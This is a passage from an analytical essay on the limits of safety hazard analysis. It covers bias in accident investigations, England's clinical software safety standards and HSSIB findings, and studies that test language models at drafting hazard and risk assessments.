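Knowing how events turned out makes a hazard look more obvious than it was, an effect psychologists call *hindsight bias*. The claim that a tool could have compared two Boeing documents may reflect this bias. The certification produced many long documents, and only someone who knew about the crashes would know which two to compare. A tool that compared all of them might have found hundreds of discrepancies, most of them harmless, and the important one could have been lost among them.

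Warnings from before the accident are more convincing, because the people who gave them didn't know what would happen. In 1996, the FAA reported that numerous alerts could make it difficult for crews to identify the main failure. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found the methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory. During the certification of the MAX, the FAA raised concerns about the cumulative effect of differences from the previous 737, but in January 2016 it accepted Boeing's reply that FAA guidance did not require anyone to consider this. Uber's training on jaywalkers shows that the company knew about them before the crash.

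Another problem is that investigators mostly study cases that ended badly. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same false reading and shaking control column, and similar alerts. A different crew switched off the electric control of the stabilizer and landed safely. The captain then told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the NTSB does not mention the automatic stabilizer movements in its account of that conversation. If the next crew had also landed safely, the public might never have heard of either flight.

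Selection can also make an ordinary feature of organizations look like a cause. Suppose that 200 companies test self-driving cars and half of them have no safety department. Six companies without a department and four with one have a fatal crash. The crash rates are then 6% and 4%, and with so few crashes the difference could easily be chance. Calculating those rates requires counting the 190 companies that had no crash. An investigator who studied only the crashes would find the department missing in 60% of them, and might consider this decisive.

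Some accident findings are less open to this doubt than others. Volvo ran simulations and Thatcham ran tests to examine directly whether automatic braking would have changed the outcome in Tempe. Nobody ran a comparable test for a safety department, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Accident reports are therefore stronger evidence about particular mechanisms than about safety culture, although culture may well have mattered more.

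Investigators also tend to find the kinds of causes they look for. Three inquiries into the 737 MAX had different purposes. The NTSB examined assumptions about pilots, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, noted in an NTSB announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The joint review examined certification, the subject of most of its recommendations. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has sections on conflicts of interest, an FAA bias in Boeing's favour and "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". These findings do not contradict one another, but someone who read about only one inquiry would get a different idea of what had gone wrong depending on which one it was.

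The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Tempe, where the NTSB assessed Uber against the four parts of a standard safety management system: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. It found weaknesses in all four and recommended that Uber finish introducing such a system. The weaknesses were real, but the framework helped determine which ones the investigators reported. Macrae's five headings could have a similar effect on anyone who feels obliged to find something for each.

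Investigators' expertise also limits what they find. The joint review team had a mandate to consider whether the design of the 737 MAX suited the people who would maintain it, but the team had no maintenance specialist, so it reached no conclusion on that question. A tool that learned about accidents from such reports would find little about maintenance in this one and could wrongly infer that maintenance had not mattered.

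## Investigations and surveys of hospital software

Accident investigators study the few organizations where something went badly wrong. Finding out whether organizations in general analyze the systems they deploy requires a survey. England is an unusually good place for one because its rules call for two risk analyses of the same health software, one by the company that makes it and one by each organization that uses it. The second analysis is meant to cover what a description of the product leaves out.

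### Two analyses of one product

The DCB0129 standard covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers hospitals and other organizations that deploy the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates both to 2009 and the current versions to 2018. Under either standard, a *clinical safety officer*, a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees the work. The work produces a *hazard log* (a running record of hazards, their controls and the remaining risk) and a *safety case* (an evidence-based argument that the system is safe).

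A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each deploying organization has to write its own for its particular use of the product, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. If ten hospitals buy the same prescribing system, there should be one manufacturer's safety case and ten local ones. The local analysis covers the product's introduction, everyday use, updates and removal.

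The local analysis exists because hospitals change the software they buy. They alter the order of steps, switch alerts on or off, and connect the product to other software. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England without assigning blame, examined this arrangement in *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026). Several manufacturers told its investigators that their responsibility ended once a hospital had configured the software. So if a hospital reconfigures a product without doing its own analysis, nobody may have analyzed the version its staff use. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer must approve any configuration change that affects safety.

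These local choices also seem to matter in England, where the national testing programme ePRaSE found that hospitals using the same manufacturer's prescribing system differed markedly in how well they prevented prescribing errors. Co and colleagues found much the same with drug alerts in the United States.

NHS England explains that health organizations currently only have to "have regard to" both standards, although Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements. Future versions will probably carry a duty to comply.

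In principle, a researcher could use the two standards to compare a manufacturer's hazard log for one product with those of twenty hospitals, and count the hazards that only the hospitals had found. Neither HSSIB nor Oskrochi and colleagues did this. It would be difficult because some manufacturers refuse to share safety documents before the hospital signs a contract, and some have asked for a non-disclosure agreement even afterwards. The existing evidence covers whether hospitals do the second analysis at all and what has gone wrong with software after they installed it.

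### The investigation of electronic prescribing

Hospital staff use electronic prescribing software to order medicines and record which doses a patient has received or missed. HSSIB investigated how hospitals buy this software and learn about its dangers. Between May 2025 and March 2026, its investigators visited six NHS trusts (the organizations that run England's public hospitals), one of them by video, and talked to 29 staff. They also held focus groups and interviews with manufacturers. The investigation did not cover training or the details of configuration.

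The investigators used STPA and its counterpart for analyzing accidents, and drew a control structure that ran from the government down to manufacturers and trusts. Because they could interview people at each level, they learned which channels carried little information. NHS England received no feedback on whether trusts complied with the two standards. Some of its staff thought the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, checked compliance. The Commission said it might confirm that a safety case existed but would be unlikely to assess one, because that takes technical skills. This resembles Hollnagel's double check, in which each person relies on the other.

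Manufacturers largely assess their own compliance. Trusts usually buy prescribing software from an approved list, which included 21 manufacturers of such software at the time. To get on the list, a manufacturer declares that its product meets DCB0129, and the body that runs the list does not verify this declaration. HSSIB found that people nevertheless assumed listed products were good or safe.

That leaves the trusts to judge the manufacturers' documents, and some lacked the staff or skills to do so. A trust buys such a system so rarely that the people involved are unlikely to do it twice, and the project team usually disbands after installation. One person said of the purchase that "the only thing that mattered was the price". When a manufacturer upgraded its software, the trust might get a list of changes instead of an updated safety case. Manufacturers complained that some trusts asked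 about safety in a formulaic way, which could give the trusts false reassurance.

HSSIB advises trusts to learn how staff handle medicines in everyday work before buying or changing a system, rather than relying on policies and procedures. This is the distinction between work-as-done and work-as-imagined. Several software manufacturers gave the same advice. A manufacturer can't observe every ward, so it depends on the hospital to describe the conditions the software will have to work in.

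The investigators could not have learned much from incident reports alone. They searched 540,646 records in the national reporting system and found 127 incidents attributed specifically to prescribing software. In many of these records, staff had left the categories blank or written so little that the cause, and sometimes the event itself, was unclear. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, had received no reports about prescribing software through its Yellow Card scheme. The scheme accepts reports about software only if the software counts as a medical device. An automated tool that relied on these databases could easily rate such software as almost harmless.

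### Cases of harm

In one earlier HSSIB investigation, a man with Parkinson's disease spent three days in an emergency department and missed some of his medicine. He lost the ability to swallow and needed a feeding tube. The prescribing software had no alert for medicines that patients must receive on time. In another investigation, staff paused an older man's blood thinner because of a nosebleed and did not restart it after a later procedure. Two days after the procedure, he had a stroke and died. The software had no prompt to review a paused medicine.

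The clearest case of a local change that introduced a hazard comes from a hospital that had recently extended its prescribing system from adult wards to children's wards. A four-year-old girl there needed 1,520 units of a blood thinner twice a day. A doctor chose an adult strength from the system's quick list, then failed to replace the automatic dose with the correct one, and prescribed 15,000 units. The software did not flag the dose. The girl received it five times, which contributed to bleeding around her brain. When investigators asked hospitals about local safety cases for such systems, one trust had only the manufacturer's original, which covered adults.

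An analyst could have anticipated this without spending an afternoon on the ward. A manager could write "We are extending an adult prescribing system to children," and a present-day language model would very probably respond with a warning about weight-based doses. The hospital needed somebody to redo the analysis when the use changed and to act on the result.

Other hazards are the same at every site. In many systems, an alphabetical menu lists penicillin close to penicillamine, a different drug. Staff recorded some patients' penicillin allergies as penicillamine allergies, and the patients then received penicillin-based antibiotics. At least one died. A hospital pharmacist reported the problem in 2019, but the national alert came only in 2025. Hospital staff suggested to HSSIB that a national draft hazard log would save each trust from starting from scratch. Such a log, or a good automated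 analysis, could include the penicillin menu hazard for all trusts.

A national log would be less useful for some of the hazards in HSSIB's *Patient safety issues associated with electronic patient record (EPR) systems* (2025). For this review, HSSIB screened the summaries of 112 of its own investigation reports, found 63 relevant, and read 50 in full. At one site, the nurses' computer on wheels did not fit into the medication room, which had no computer of its own, so they copied the prescription onto paper and prepared the medicine from that. A generic list might warn that staff could resort to paper, but only someone who had seen the room would know that these nurses had no other option.

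A hospital in the same review failed to send some discharge summaries for about a year, and one patient came to harm. The unit where the problem began used the same record system as the rest of the trust but had a different procedure for signing off summaries, which its staff were unclear about. An analysis of the trust's record system as a whole could easily have missed this difference. HSSIB also heard from family doctors who knew summaries had not arrived but had not told the hospital. In several investigations, hospitals had taken the absence of complaints as a sign that a system was working.

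Except for the penicillin errors, these cases come from investigations that HSSIB chose to open, so they can't show how common such failures are. HSSIB also did not test whether a better local analysis would have prevented the failures. In the two cases of missing alerts, a trust might have identified the hazard and still found that the product could not address it.

### How often hospitals do the second analysis

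Oskrochi and colleagues tried to measure how many products have the required analyses. In early 2025, they sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 organizations, made up of NHS trusts and the regional boards that plan local services. They received 204 replies, of which 178 gave a number of products in use. The total was 14,747 deployments, and a product that ten trusts use counts ten times. Fewer organizations could say which safety cases they held, so each percentage below is based on part of the total:

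| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Both the manufacturer's and the local one | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Only the manufacturer's | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Only the local one | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

Adding the rows shows that about 26% of deployments had a manufacturer's safety case and about 22% had a local one. Organizations that had the manufacturer's analysis still lacked their own about a third of the time. The headline claim that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance is an extrapolation to all 14,747 deployments, while the organizations themselves reported 5,982.

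The median organization had both safety cases for 25.6% of its products, and the mean was 34.7%. Across all deployments the figure was only 17.3%, so organizations that reported more products tended to have a smaller share of them fully assured. A longer list may be harder to keep up with, but organizations also disagreed about what to count. Some trusts reported three products and one reported 1,115, while one organization said only its "five core EPR systems" fell under the standards. An organization that counts only its best-known systems will look more compliant than one that searches thoroughly.

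A BMJ Group press release from August 2026 gives slightly higher totals than the original paper: 14,848 technologies (101 more), 211 replies (seven more) and 37 organizations that claimed exemptions (one more). A few late replies would explain all three differences, though the press release does not give a reason. The differences do not change the main percentages.

In a follow-up in BMJ Innovations, *Unfit for the future?*, Roy-Highley and colleagues examined why compliance was so low. They analyzed unpublished staffing figures and the comments that organizations had added to their replies. They identified four causes that reinforce one another: poor understanding of the standards, weak oversight, ineffective procedures for checking products, and adding the safety officer's job to someone's existing role. Some organizations had refused to answer, citing exemptions meant for crime prevention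 or for health and safety, which suggests that they did not know what clinical safety meant.

The result is less surprising given the staffing figures. Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, and the comments suggested that even this was an overestimate. In the original survey, the average trust reported 107 deployments. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, that leaves less than three days a year for each deployment, including updates. Oskrochi and colleagues add that officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. With so little time and training, few people could learn how a ward really uses its software, whatever method they followed.

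One of the researchers, Oskrochi, is a paid safety officer for digital health companies, and another owns a consultancy that sells such services. These financial interests are a reason to be careful with the more alarming conclusions, but they don't make the counts wrong, since the counts come from the organizations' own replies.

### An absent analysis and a blind one

Most English hospital software therefore lacks the analysis that is supposed to capture local context. This differs from context blindness, where an analysis exists but doesn't distinguish one hospital from another. The 70% is not evidence that human analysts overlook how organizations work, because in most of these cases there is no record that any analyst tried to examine this.

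Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the analyses that do exist. They mention safety cases that organizations barely altered from a template, did not update after the system changed, or copied whole from another organization. A copied safety case would count towards the 17.3%, even though it would be a plain example of context blindness. The share of deployments with a useful local analysis is therefore probably lower than the share with a document.

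The distinction matters for automation because the two failures call for different remedies. A language model could draft a hazard log for each of a trust's 107 deployments at little cost, and a trust with no analysis might well benefit, as the case of the adult prescribing system suggests. But if the model worked only from product descriptions, the resulting safety cases could contain hardly any information about the trust itself, and a survey that counted documents would still record a great improvement.

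Missing paperwork does not prove that patients came to harm. The survey had no data on injuries, or on how complex or widely used each product was. A council of safety officers has argued that old systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with examples of faults that stayed hidden for a long time, such as an error in a heart-risk calculator that affected more than 260,000 people and took seven years to be discovered. The examples are a fair answer to the claim that a system with no known problems is safe, but they do not show that a safety case would have found the error, or that hospitals with safety cases harm fewer patients. Comparing the ePRaSE scores of trusts with and without a local safety case for their prescribing system would be a first step towards testing this.

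These findings mostly concern ordinary software, such as record and prescribing systems, and the survey did not count AI separately. The organizational problems probably apply to AI too, since the same safety officers have to assess AI products. NHS England acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI and has been consulting on a revision.

### The investigation of AI scribes

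On August 6, 2026, HSSIB opened an investigation of AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, as HTN reported in *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives three reasons: hospitals are adopting scribes before their safety has been established, research and national programmes have focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients, and the routes for reporting AI incidents may not be good enough to reveal new dangers.

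The last concern has some support. According to a news story summarized by Patient Safety Learning, a patient safety organization, the MHRA received only five reports about scribes in one twelve-month period. Experts had expected more, and thought that many providers did not know about the reporting scheme or were too busy to use it. Hospitals can also hardly analyze deployments they do not know about, and Healthcare Management's *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes a letter in which NHS England warned that doctors were widely using scribes that did not meet its standards.

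A recent decision may further reduce the number of reports. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, confirms that some scribes that only transcribe, summarize or draft text for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Problems with those products would seem to fall outside the MHRA's scheme, as they do for much prescribing software. Hospitals remain responsible for deploying scribes safely, and clinicians for checking their output. Field researchers in Toronto and the English Midlands have found that this checking takes time and may become less effective.

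HSSIB will ask how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, what risks they create, and who people think is accountable for them. Unlike what staff tell a hospital's own safety officer, what they tell HSSIB's investigators is protected by law from later use in deciding blame or liability. Baker (2026), who chairs HSSIB, argues in *Building a safer future for patients* that without this protection people may not speak openly about workarounds and pressures. Baker also thinks that nobody can understand the risks of AI by examining algorithms in isolation. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027. NHS England is already setting up national support to help hospitals adopt scribes, starting with outpatient clinics.

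## Tests of tools that work from a written description

An English hospital trust with one safety officer and a hundred products might reasonably have a language model draft its missing safety cases. Researchers have been testing such drafts since 2023, usually by giving a model a written description of a system, having it produce part of a hazard analysis, and asking people to judge the result.

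The meaning of the result depends on what the judges look for. Suppose a ward has 20 serious hazards and a tool lists ten, all of them real. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. A pharmacist who reads the list will probably find every item plausible, and may not think of the other ten. Recall is the most relevant measure for a tool that people suspect of overlooking things. Somebody has to know about all 20 hazards to calculate it, which makes it the hardest measure to obtain, and most researchers have measured something easier.

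### Early results

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) described a water heater to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, and asked it 78 questions based on STPA's guide words. One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could heat the outgoing water above 90 degrees. The researchers classified every word of the answers. They found something correct and useful in 50 answers (64%) and an error in 46 (59%), so at least 18 answers contained both. Only 35% of the words were correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest version of the heater to 36% for the most complex.

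These figures are closer to precision than to recall. The researchers listed the dangerous events themselves and told ChatGPT there were no others. In preliminary trials without that statement, ChatGPT had suggested more, such as the water in the tank freezing. The statement kept the answers on topic, but the experiment therefore could not show whether ChatGPT would notice a hazard the researchers had left out.

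Other early testers found that ChatGPT did not apply the method well. According to *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), it could not produce a single hazard that met the handbook's definition. When the analyst asked again, it suggested that a satellite's onboard processor might fail to carry out commands, but the handbook would class this fault in one component as a cause rather than a hazard. For *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each carry out whole analyses alone. They found weaknesses in both models' work, although ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

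Siddique summarizes two further tests. Qi and colleagues had four leading models write HAZOP scenarios, and between 19% and 37% were valid, depending on the model. Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 needed an expert's correction. Both results concern precision, so they show how much of the output an expert would have to reject or repair, but not how many hazards were missing from it.

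Raeisdanaei and colleagues were more positive, reporting high accuracy on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built. Current AI models would very probably do better on all of these tasks, and the early figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### Car safety and "context omission"

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They collected 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had analyzed in workshops for real car projects. In every case the car produces drive force that it should not, but the road, weather, speed and traffic vary.

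The model first describes what would happen and who would be at risk. It then rates how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries could be, and how easily the driver or others could avoid them. A table in the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, converts these three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough. Levels A to D have increasingly strict requirements.

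After seeing three worked examples, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 at naming the people at risk. They were much worse at explaining how the event would unfold in the particular situation, where the best score was 0.200. Another language model scored each answer by comparing it with the engineers' text. Wu and colleagues checked 180 of its judgments against those of certified engineers and found close agreement.

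The models also had difficulty with the safety levels. GPT-5.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.261 out of 1. This measure combines precision and recall for each level, then averages the results across levels. A program with a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased the share of level A to C cases that they put in QM, the most dangerous kind of error, from 14.9% to 41.0%.

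Wu and colleagues call one common failure "context omission", in which the model describes the malfunction correctly but leaves out a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. This resembles context blindness, but the missing context is about the road rather than an organization, and the input normally includes such facts.

Their printed example is less clear. The engineers' text has a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model's text describes a "straight urban road" and does not mention the distance. The scenario, as printed, gives the distance but not the slope, so the model left out one fact it was given and another it could hardly have inferred. If many of the engineers' texts contain facts missing from the scenarios, the low scores partly reflect missing information and not only poor use of what the models had.

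The other common failure was misjudging whether a driver could avoid harm. In one case, a person was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated the harm fairly easy to avoid, but the model rated it very difficult to avoid, which raised the safety level from B to D. The engineers' rating is itself a prediction about human behaviour, like Boeing's assumption about its pilots. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the ratings and other annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest, so the benchmark is a careful record of professional opinion, but it doesn't show what drivers would do.

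SAFARI also cannot show which hazards a model would miss in a whole car, because the input always includes the malfunction and the resulting hazard.

### What forestry experts thought

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) asked 12 safety and security experts to judge a language model's risk analysis of self-driving forestry machines. The team used the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023, because they could run it on their own computers and keep confidential documents private. The model could search 33 documents, including a description of the project and a railway risk assessment. Each expert tried the model for 10 to 15 minutes and also assessed a complete risk document it had written.

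None of the experts considered the document trustworthy. Nine noticed missing information, eight thought parts were inaccurate, and five found parts too generic. For example, the document listed "Software Component" as something to protect, but not the drone's navigation. One expert defended the generic items, saying that "you may miss the obvious things". Seven did think that the threat actors and some other parts were correct, and ten said they would use the tool in their work.

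The study measured the experts' opinions of the document's quality. They knew what such documents should contain, so they could tell that it had no system diagram and did not specify the hardware, but they may not have known which hazards it left out. Eleven of the twelve experts worked for the same company, so another group might have had different expectations. A newer model would probably write a more specific document from the same files, but somebody would still have to supply any hardware details missing from the files.

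### Ratings with no right answer

A list that includes the right hazard can still mislead if it rates that hazard wrongly, as happened with MCAS. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared how five models from 2025 and 50 people rated the risk of 18 answers that an invented company had given to a security questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the people's averaged 3.60. The two sets of ratings mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.81.

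The company is fictional, so nobody can say whether the people's average or the models' is closer to the truth, though Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. The people also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44, which is larger than the gap of 1.66 between people and models. Only 21 of the 50 worked in information security, and most of the others worked in fields such as software and infrastructure. Senior staff and specialists gave an average of 3.87, and everyone else gave 3.12. The difference between 3.12 and ChatGPT 5's average of 2.92 could be chance.

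The gap was smaller for suppliers and other third parties than for most topics, and Pinto and colleagues suggest that models may understand external threats better than internal ones. Their own figures offer only weak support for this:

| Topic of the answer | Average of the five models | Average of the 50 people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security training for staff | 3.52 | 3.80 | 0.28 |
| Suppliers and other third parties | 3.14 | 4.00 | 0.86 |
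| Inventory of software | 4.26 | 5.50 | 1.24 |
| Secure configuration of systems | 1.28 | 3.70 | 2.42 |
| Inventory of hardware | 1.18 | 3.70 | 2.52 |

The gap between the models and the people was smallest on staff training, which is an internal matter. Another explanation is that the models relied more on the wording of the answers. The company admitted that its software inventory was only 85% complete, and said it trained staff and reviewed suppliers just once a year. The models were fairly close to the people on these topics. They were furthest away where the company claimed almost complete coverage, as with its hardware and system settings.

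The answers are work-as-disclosed. The researchers modelled them on real questionnaires, in which companies tend to describe their security favourably. Experienced people may have discounted the confident answers because they have seen what such answers can leave out. If so, they were using general knowledge about organizations that the models either lacked or did not apply. Eighteen answers are too few to establish this, but researchers could test it by giving models the same answers with and without a warning that the company wrote them to win a contract.

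*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports more detailed estimates for a ransomware attack on smaller companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Nine security experts estimated how AI systems of increasing ability would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions in the roles of five imaginary experts.

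For probabilities, the model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, they were often lower, by as much as 70%. Such differences accumulate because expected harm is a product:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If a model's figures for the three quantities are each half the experts' figures, and its figure for the chance of success is the same as theirs, its estimate of the harm will be an eighth of theirs. In the study, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

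Agreement is also easier to reach on probabilities, because they must be between 0 and 1, and the experts differed much more among themselves about quantities. Some judgments were odd on both sides. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, and the model sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less. Because the questions concerned future attacks, the study could measure agreement but not accuracy. Siddique cites a study by Collier and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Models were adequate at identifying hazards but did poorly at numerical risk assessment.

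### Risks for 2,078 job tasks

None of these tests looked specifically for organizational hazards. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, came closer by asking what could go wrong when AI agents take over or assist with people's work. They took descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote up to five risk scenarios for each task, for a total of 8,356.

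The results are evidence against the simple claim that automated tools ignore people and organizations. The largest category was mistaken actions by the agent, but 21.3% of the scenarios concerned the erosion of workers' abilities. Most of these (1,420) described workers who stop questioning or checking the agent's output. A small model identified this hazard, which is also the one on the batch-signing ward, from one-sentence task descriptions.

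However, La Malfa and colleagues had instructed the model to consider three layers of risk, including this kind: the agent's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its wider effects. The 1,782 erosion scenarios amount to almost one for each of the 2,078 tasks. A prompt that requests a few risks per task, including some about human interaction, could easily produce such a number whatever the workplaces were like. The researchers warn that the percentages describe only their collection of scenarios, not how common the risks are at work. Still, the result suggests that tools whose templates have no questions about people could be easily improved by adding some.

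The O\*NET descriptions are also a clear case of work-as-imagined. One of an acute care nurse's tasks is to "Diagnose acute conditions that could result in rapid physiological deterioration." That description fits both a well-staffed unit and one where a single nurse covers two wards, so the method gives both the same scenarios. The model rated 79% of the erosion scenarios as "limited" in severity, but it had no information about how many errors a particular worker was supposed to catch. La Malfa and colleagues recommend adding staffing constraints and safety culture in future work, and comparing the scenarios with field studies and incident reports.

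Forty-five self-reported workers in ten of the occupations rated ten scenarios for each occupation. Their scores averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. The 450 ratings cover about 100 different scenarios, or roughly 1% of the total. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated all the scenarios and gave an average of 4.81 for plausibility.

The scores are good, but nobody asked the workers which risks were missing. A nurse could give every scenario full marks and still know of a worse danger that was not listed. Plausibility ratings may even favour familiar risks over local ones, because a scenario that could happen anywhere is easy to believe. Gemini 3 Flash gave the scenarios only 1.80 out of 5 for originality, while the workers gave them 2.96. La Malfa and colleagues ask whether some new kinds of risk are harder for a language model to foresee.

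One study's data include a small, unplanned test of the model's recall. The study combined 8,356 generated scenarios with 222 real incidents from public databases and 11 failures from an experiment with AI agents, then sorted them all into 15 categories. None of the generated scenarios fell into the category of geopolitical and security risks, so the model had missed a whole kind of event that had already happened. A better prompt or model could probably fill a gap in such general categories. Incident databases would be much less useful for finding missed organizational hazards, because the databases have large gaps themselves.

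La Malfa and colleagues also compared their categories with ten established classifications of AI risk. None had a full equivalent for operational failures, and eight did not cover them at all. The researchers made this comparison to support their own classification, so they had an interest in finding gaps. But if they are right, a questionnaire based on one of the older classifications could leave out much of what goes wrong inside an organization.

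### What a fair test would need

To measure recall, researchers need a set of hazards from a real deployment that people found without the tool's help. Siddique correctly objects that nobody can know the complete set beforehand, because some failures appear only years later. But researchers can estimate how many hazards they are missing by using two separate teams. Suppose one team watches the work and finds 30 hazards, while another interviews staff and finds 20, including 15 that the first team also found. The interviewers found half of the observers' hazards. If they also found half of all hazards, the total is about 40. Together the teams found 35, so about five remain unknown. The true total would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same hazards, such as shortcuts that staff conceal.

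The test also needs human analysts who receive the same documents as the tool. Suppose that 12 of a ward's 20 hazards follow from its description and eight depend on local facts. The tool finds ten of the 12, and people with the same description find nine. Another group spends a week on the ward and finds the same nine plus six of the local hazards. The tool did slightly better than people with the same evidence, and the visitors found more hazards because they spent time on the ward. Comparing only the tool with the visitors, ten hazards against 15, would wrongly suggest that people are better analysts.

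To test context blindness directly, researchers could include pairs of deployments with the same written description and ask which one has a given hazard. Neither people nor software should do better than chance from that description alone. The judges should not know who wrote each hazard list, and the deployments should be too recent to be in the models' training data.

*Beyond Words* (2024) uses part of this design. Human analysts and language models examined the same security scenarios, and senior reviewers compared their answers with a list of expected findings. The reviewers could add to the list any valid new risk they found in an answer. This handles disagreement among experts sensibly, but it cannot reveal a risk that everyone missed. The study also had only two human analysts, with three and five years' experience, while the reviewers had between 15 and 45. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring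 the Role of Large Language Models*, likewise compared models' safety analyses with those of experienced engineers, using descriptions of real systems.

The main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Models | Standard of comparison | What it measured | Did people analyze the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | GPT-3 | The researchers' own judgment | Correctness and usefulness | No |
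| Gültekin and colleagues | Llama 2 | Opinions of 12 experts | Perceived quality | No |
| Murray and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Estimates by nine experts | Agreement | Yes, for one scenario |
| Pinto and colleagues | Five models from 2025 | Ratings by 50 people | Agreement | Yes |
| La Malfa and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Opinions of 45 workers | Plausibility | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Nine models, including GPT-5.5 | Engineers' analyses from real projects | Agreement | Not necessarily, since the engineers worked on the projects |

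None of these studies has both an independently established set of hazards from a real deployment and human analysts working from the same documents, so they can't show how many organizational hazards the tools miss, or whether people given only a description would miss fewer.

Several of the models were also old when the researchers published. Gültekin and colleagues used a model that was about two years old, as did La Malfa and colleagues. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) included GPT-4o, from 2024, and Google retired another of the planned models before the experiments began. The models in SAFARI are the most recent, but companies have since released stronger ones. Newer models may well make fewer errors in applying STPA or rating a car's safety level, but they would still need someone to tell them that the road runs downhill or that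 the nurse is covering two wards.

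## Tests in which the tool is given more context

If automated analyses mainly lack facts, they should improve when given more. Researchers have tried supplying a person's circumstances, evidence from accident investigations, reports of earlier incidents, and the complete files of a simulated company. None of the experiments compared a tool's hazard list with what observers found at a real workplace, but they help distinguish a lack of facts from an inability to use them.

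### A person's circumstances

The simplest test keeps an AI system's output the same and changes only what the assessor knows. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) did this with advice on health and personal finance. They prepared 48 questions that almost anyone might ask, modelled on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

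The judge rated the answers first for a generic user and then for particular users with low, medium or high vulnerability. People with experience in health care or financial advice had invented these users and described each in a profile of 14 facts, such as income and debt. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, and scored between 5 and 6 for users with low vulnerability. The ratings without a profile were therefore much too lenient for highly vulnerable users and slightly too strict for those with low vulnerability. Similarly, a single risk estimate for both wards is too low for the ward that signs in batches and too high for the careful one.

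Real users might mention their circumstances, so a second experiment added one, three or five facts to each question before the models answered it. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, which closed about half of the gap. The experiment tested both the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention. The choice made no significant difference, probably because the two lists largely overlapped. Even users who mentioned five relevant facts would therefore leave out things that affected the judge's scores.

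However, nobody compared o3's ratings with those of clinicians or financial advisers. A judge that deducted two points whenever a profile mentioned debt or illness, regardless of the advice, would have produced much the same scores. The study also concerns individuals, who can state their income in one sentence, rather than organizations. Nobody on the invented ward could state the pharmacist's catch rate, because nobody there has measured it.

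### Evidence from accident investigations

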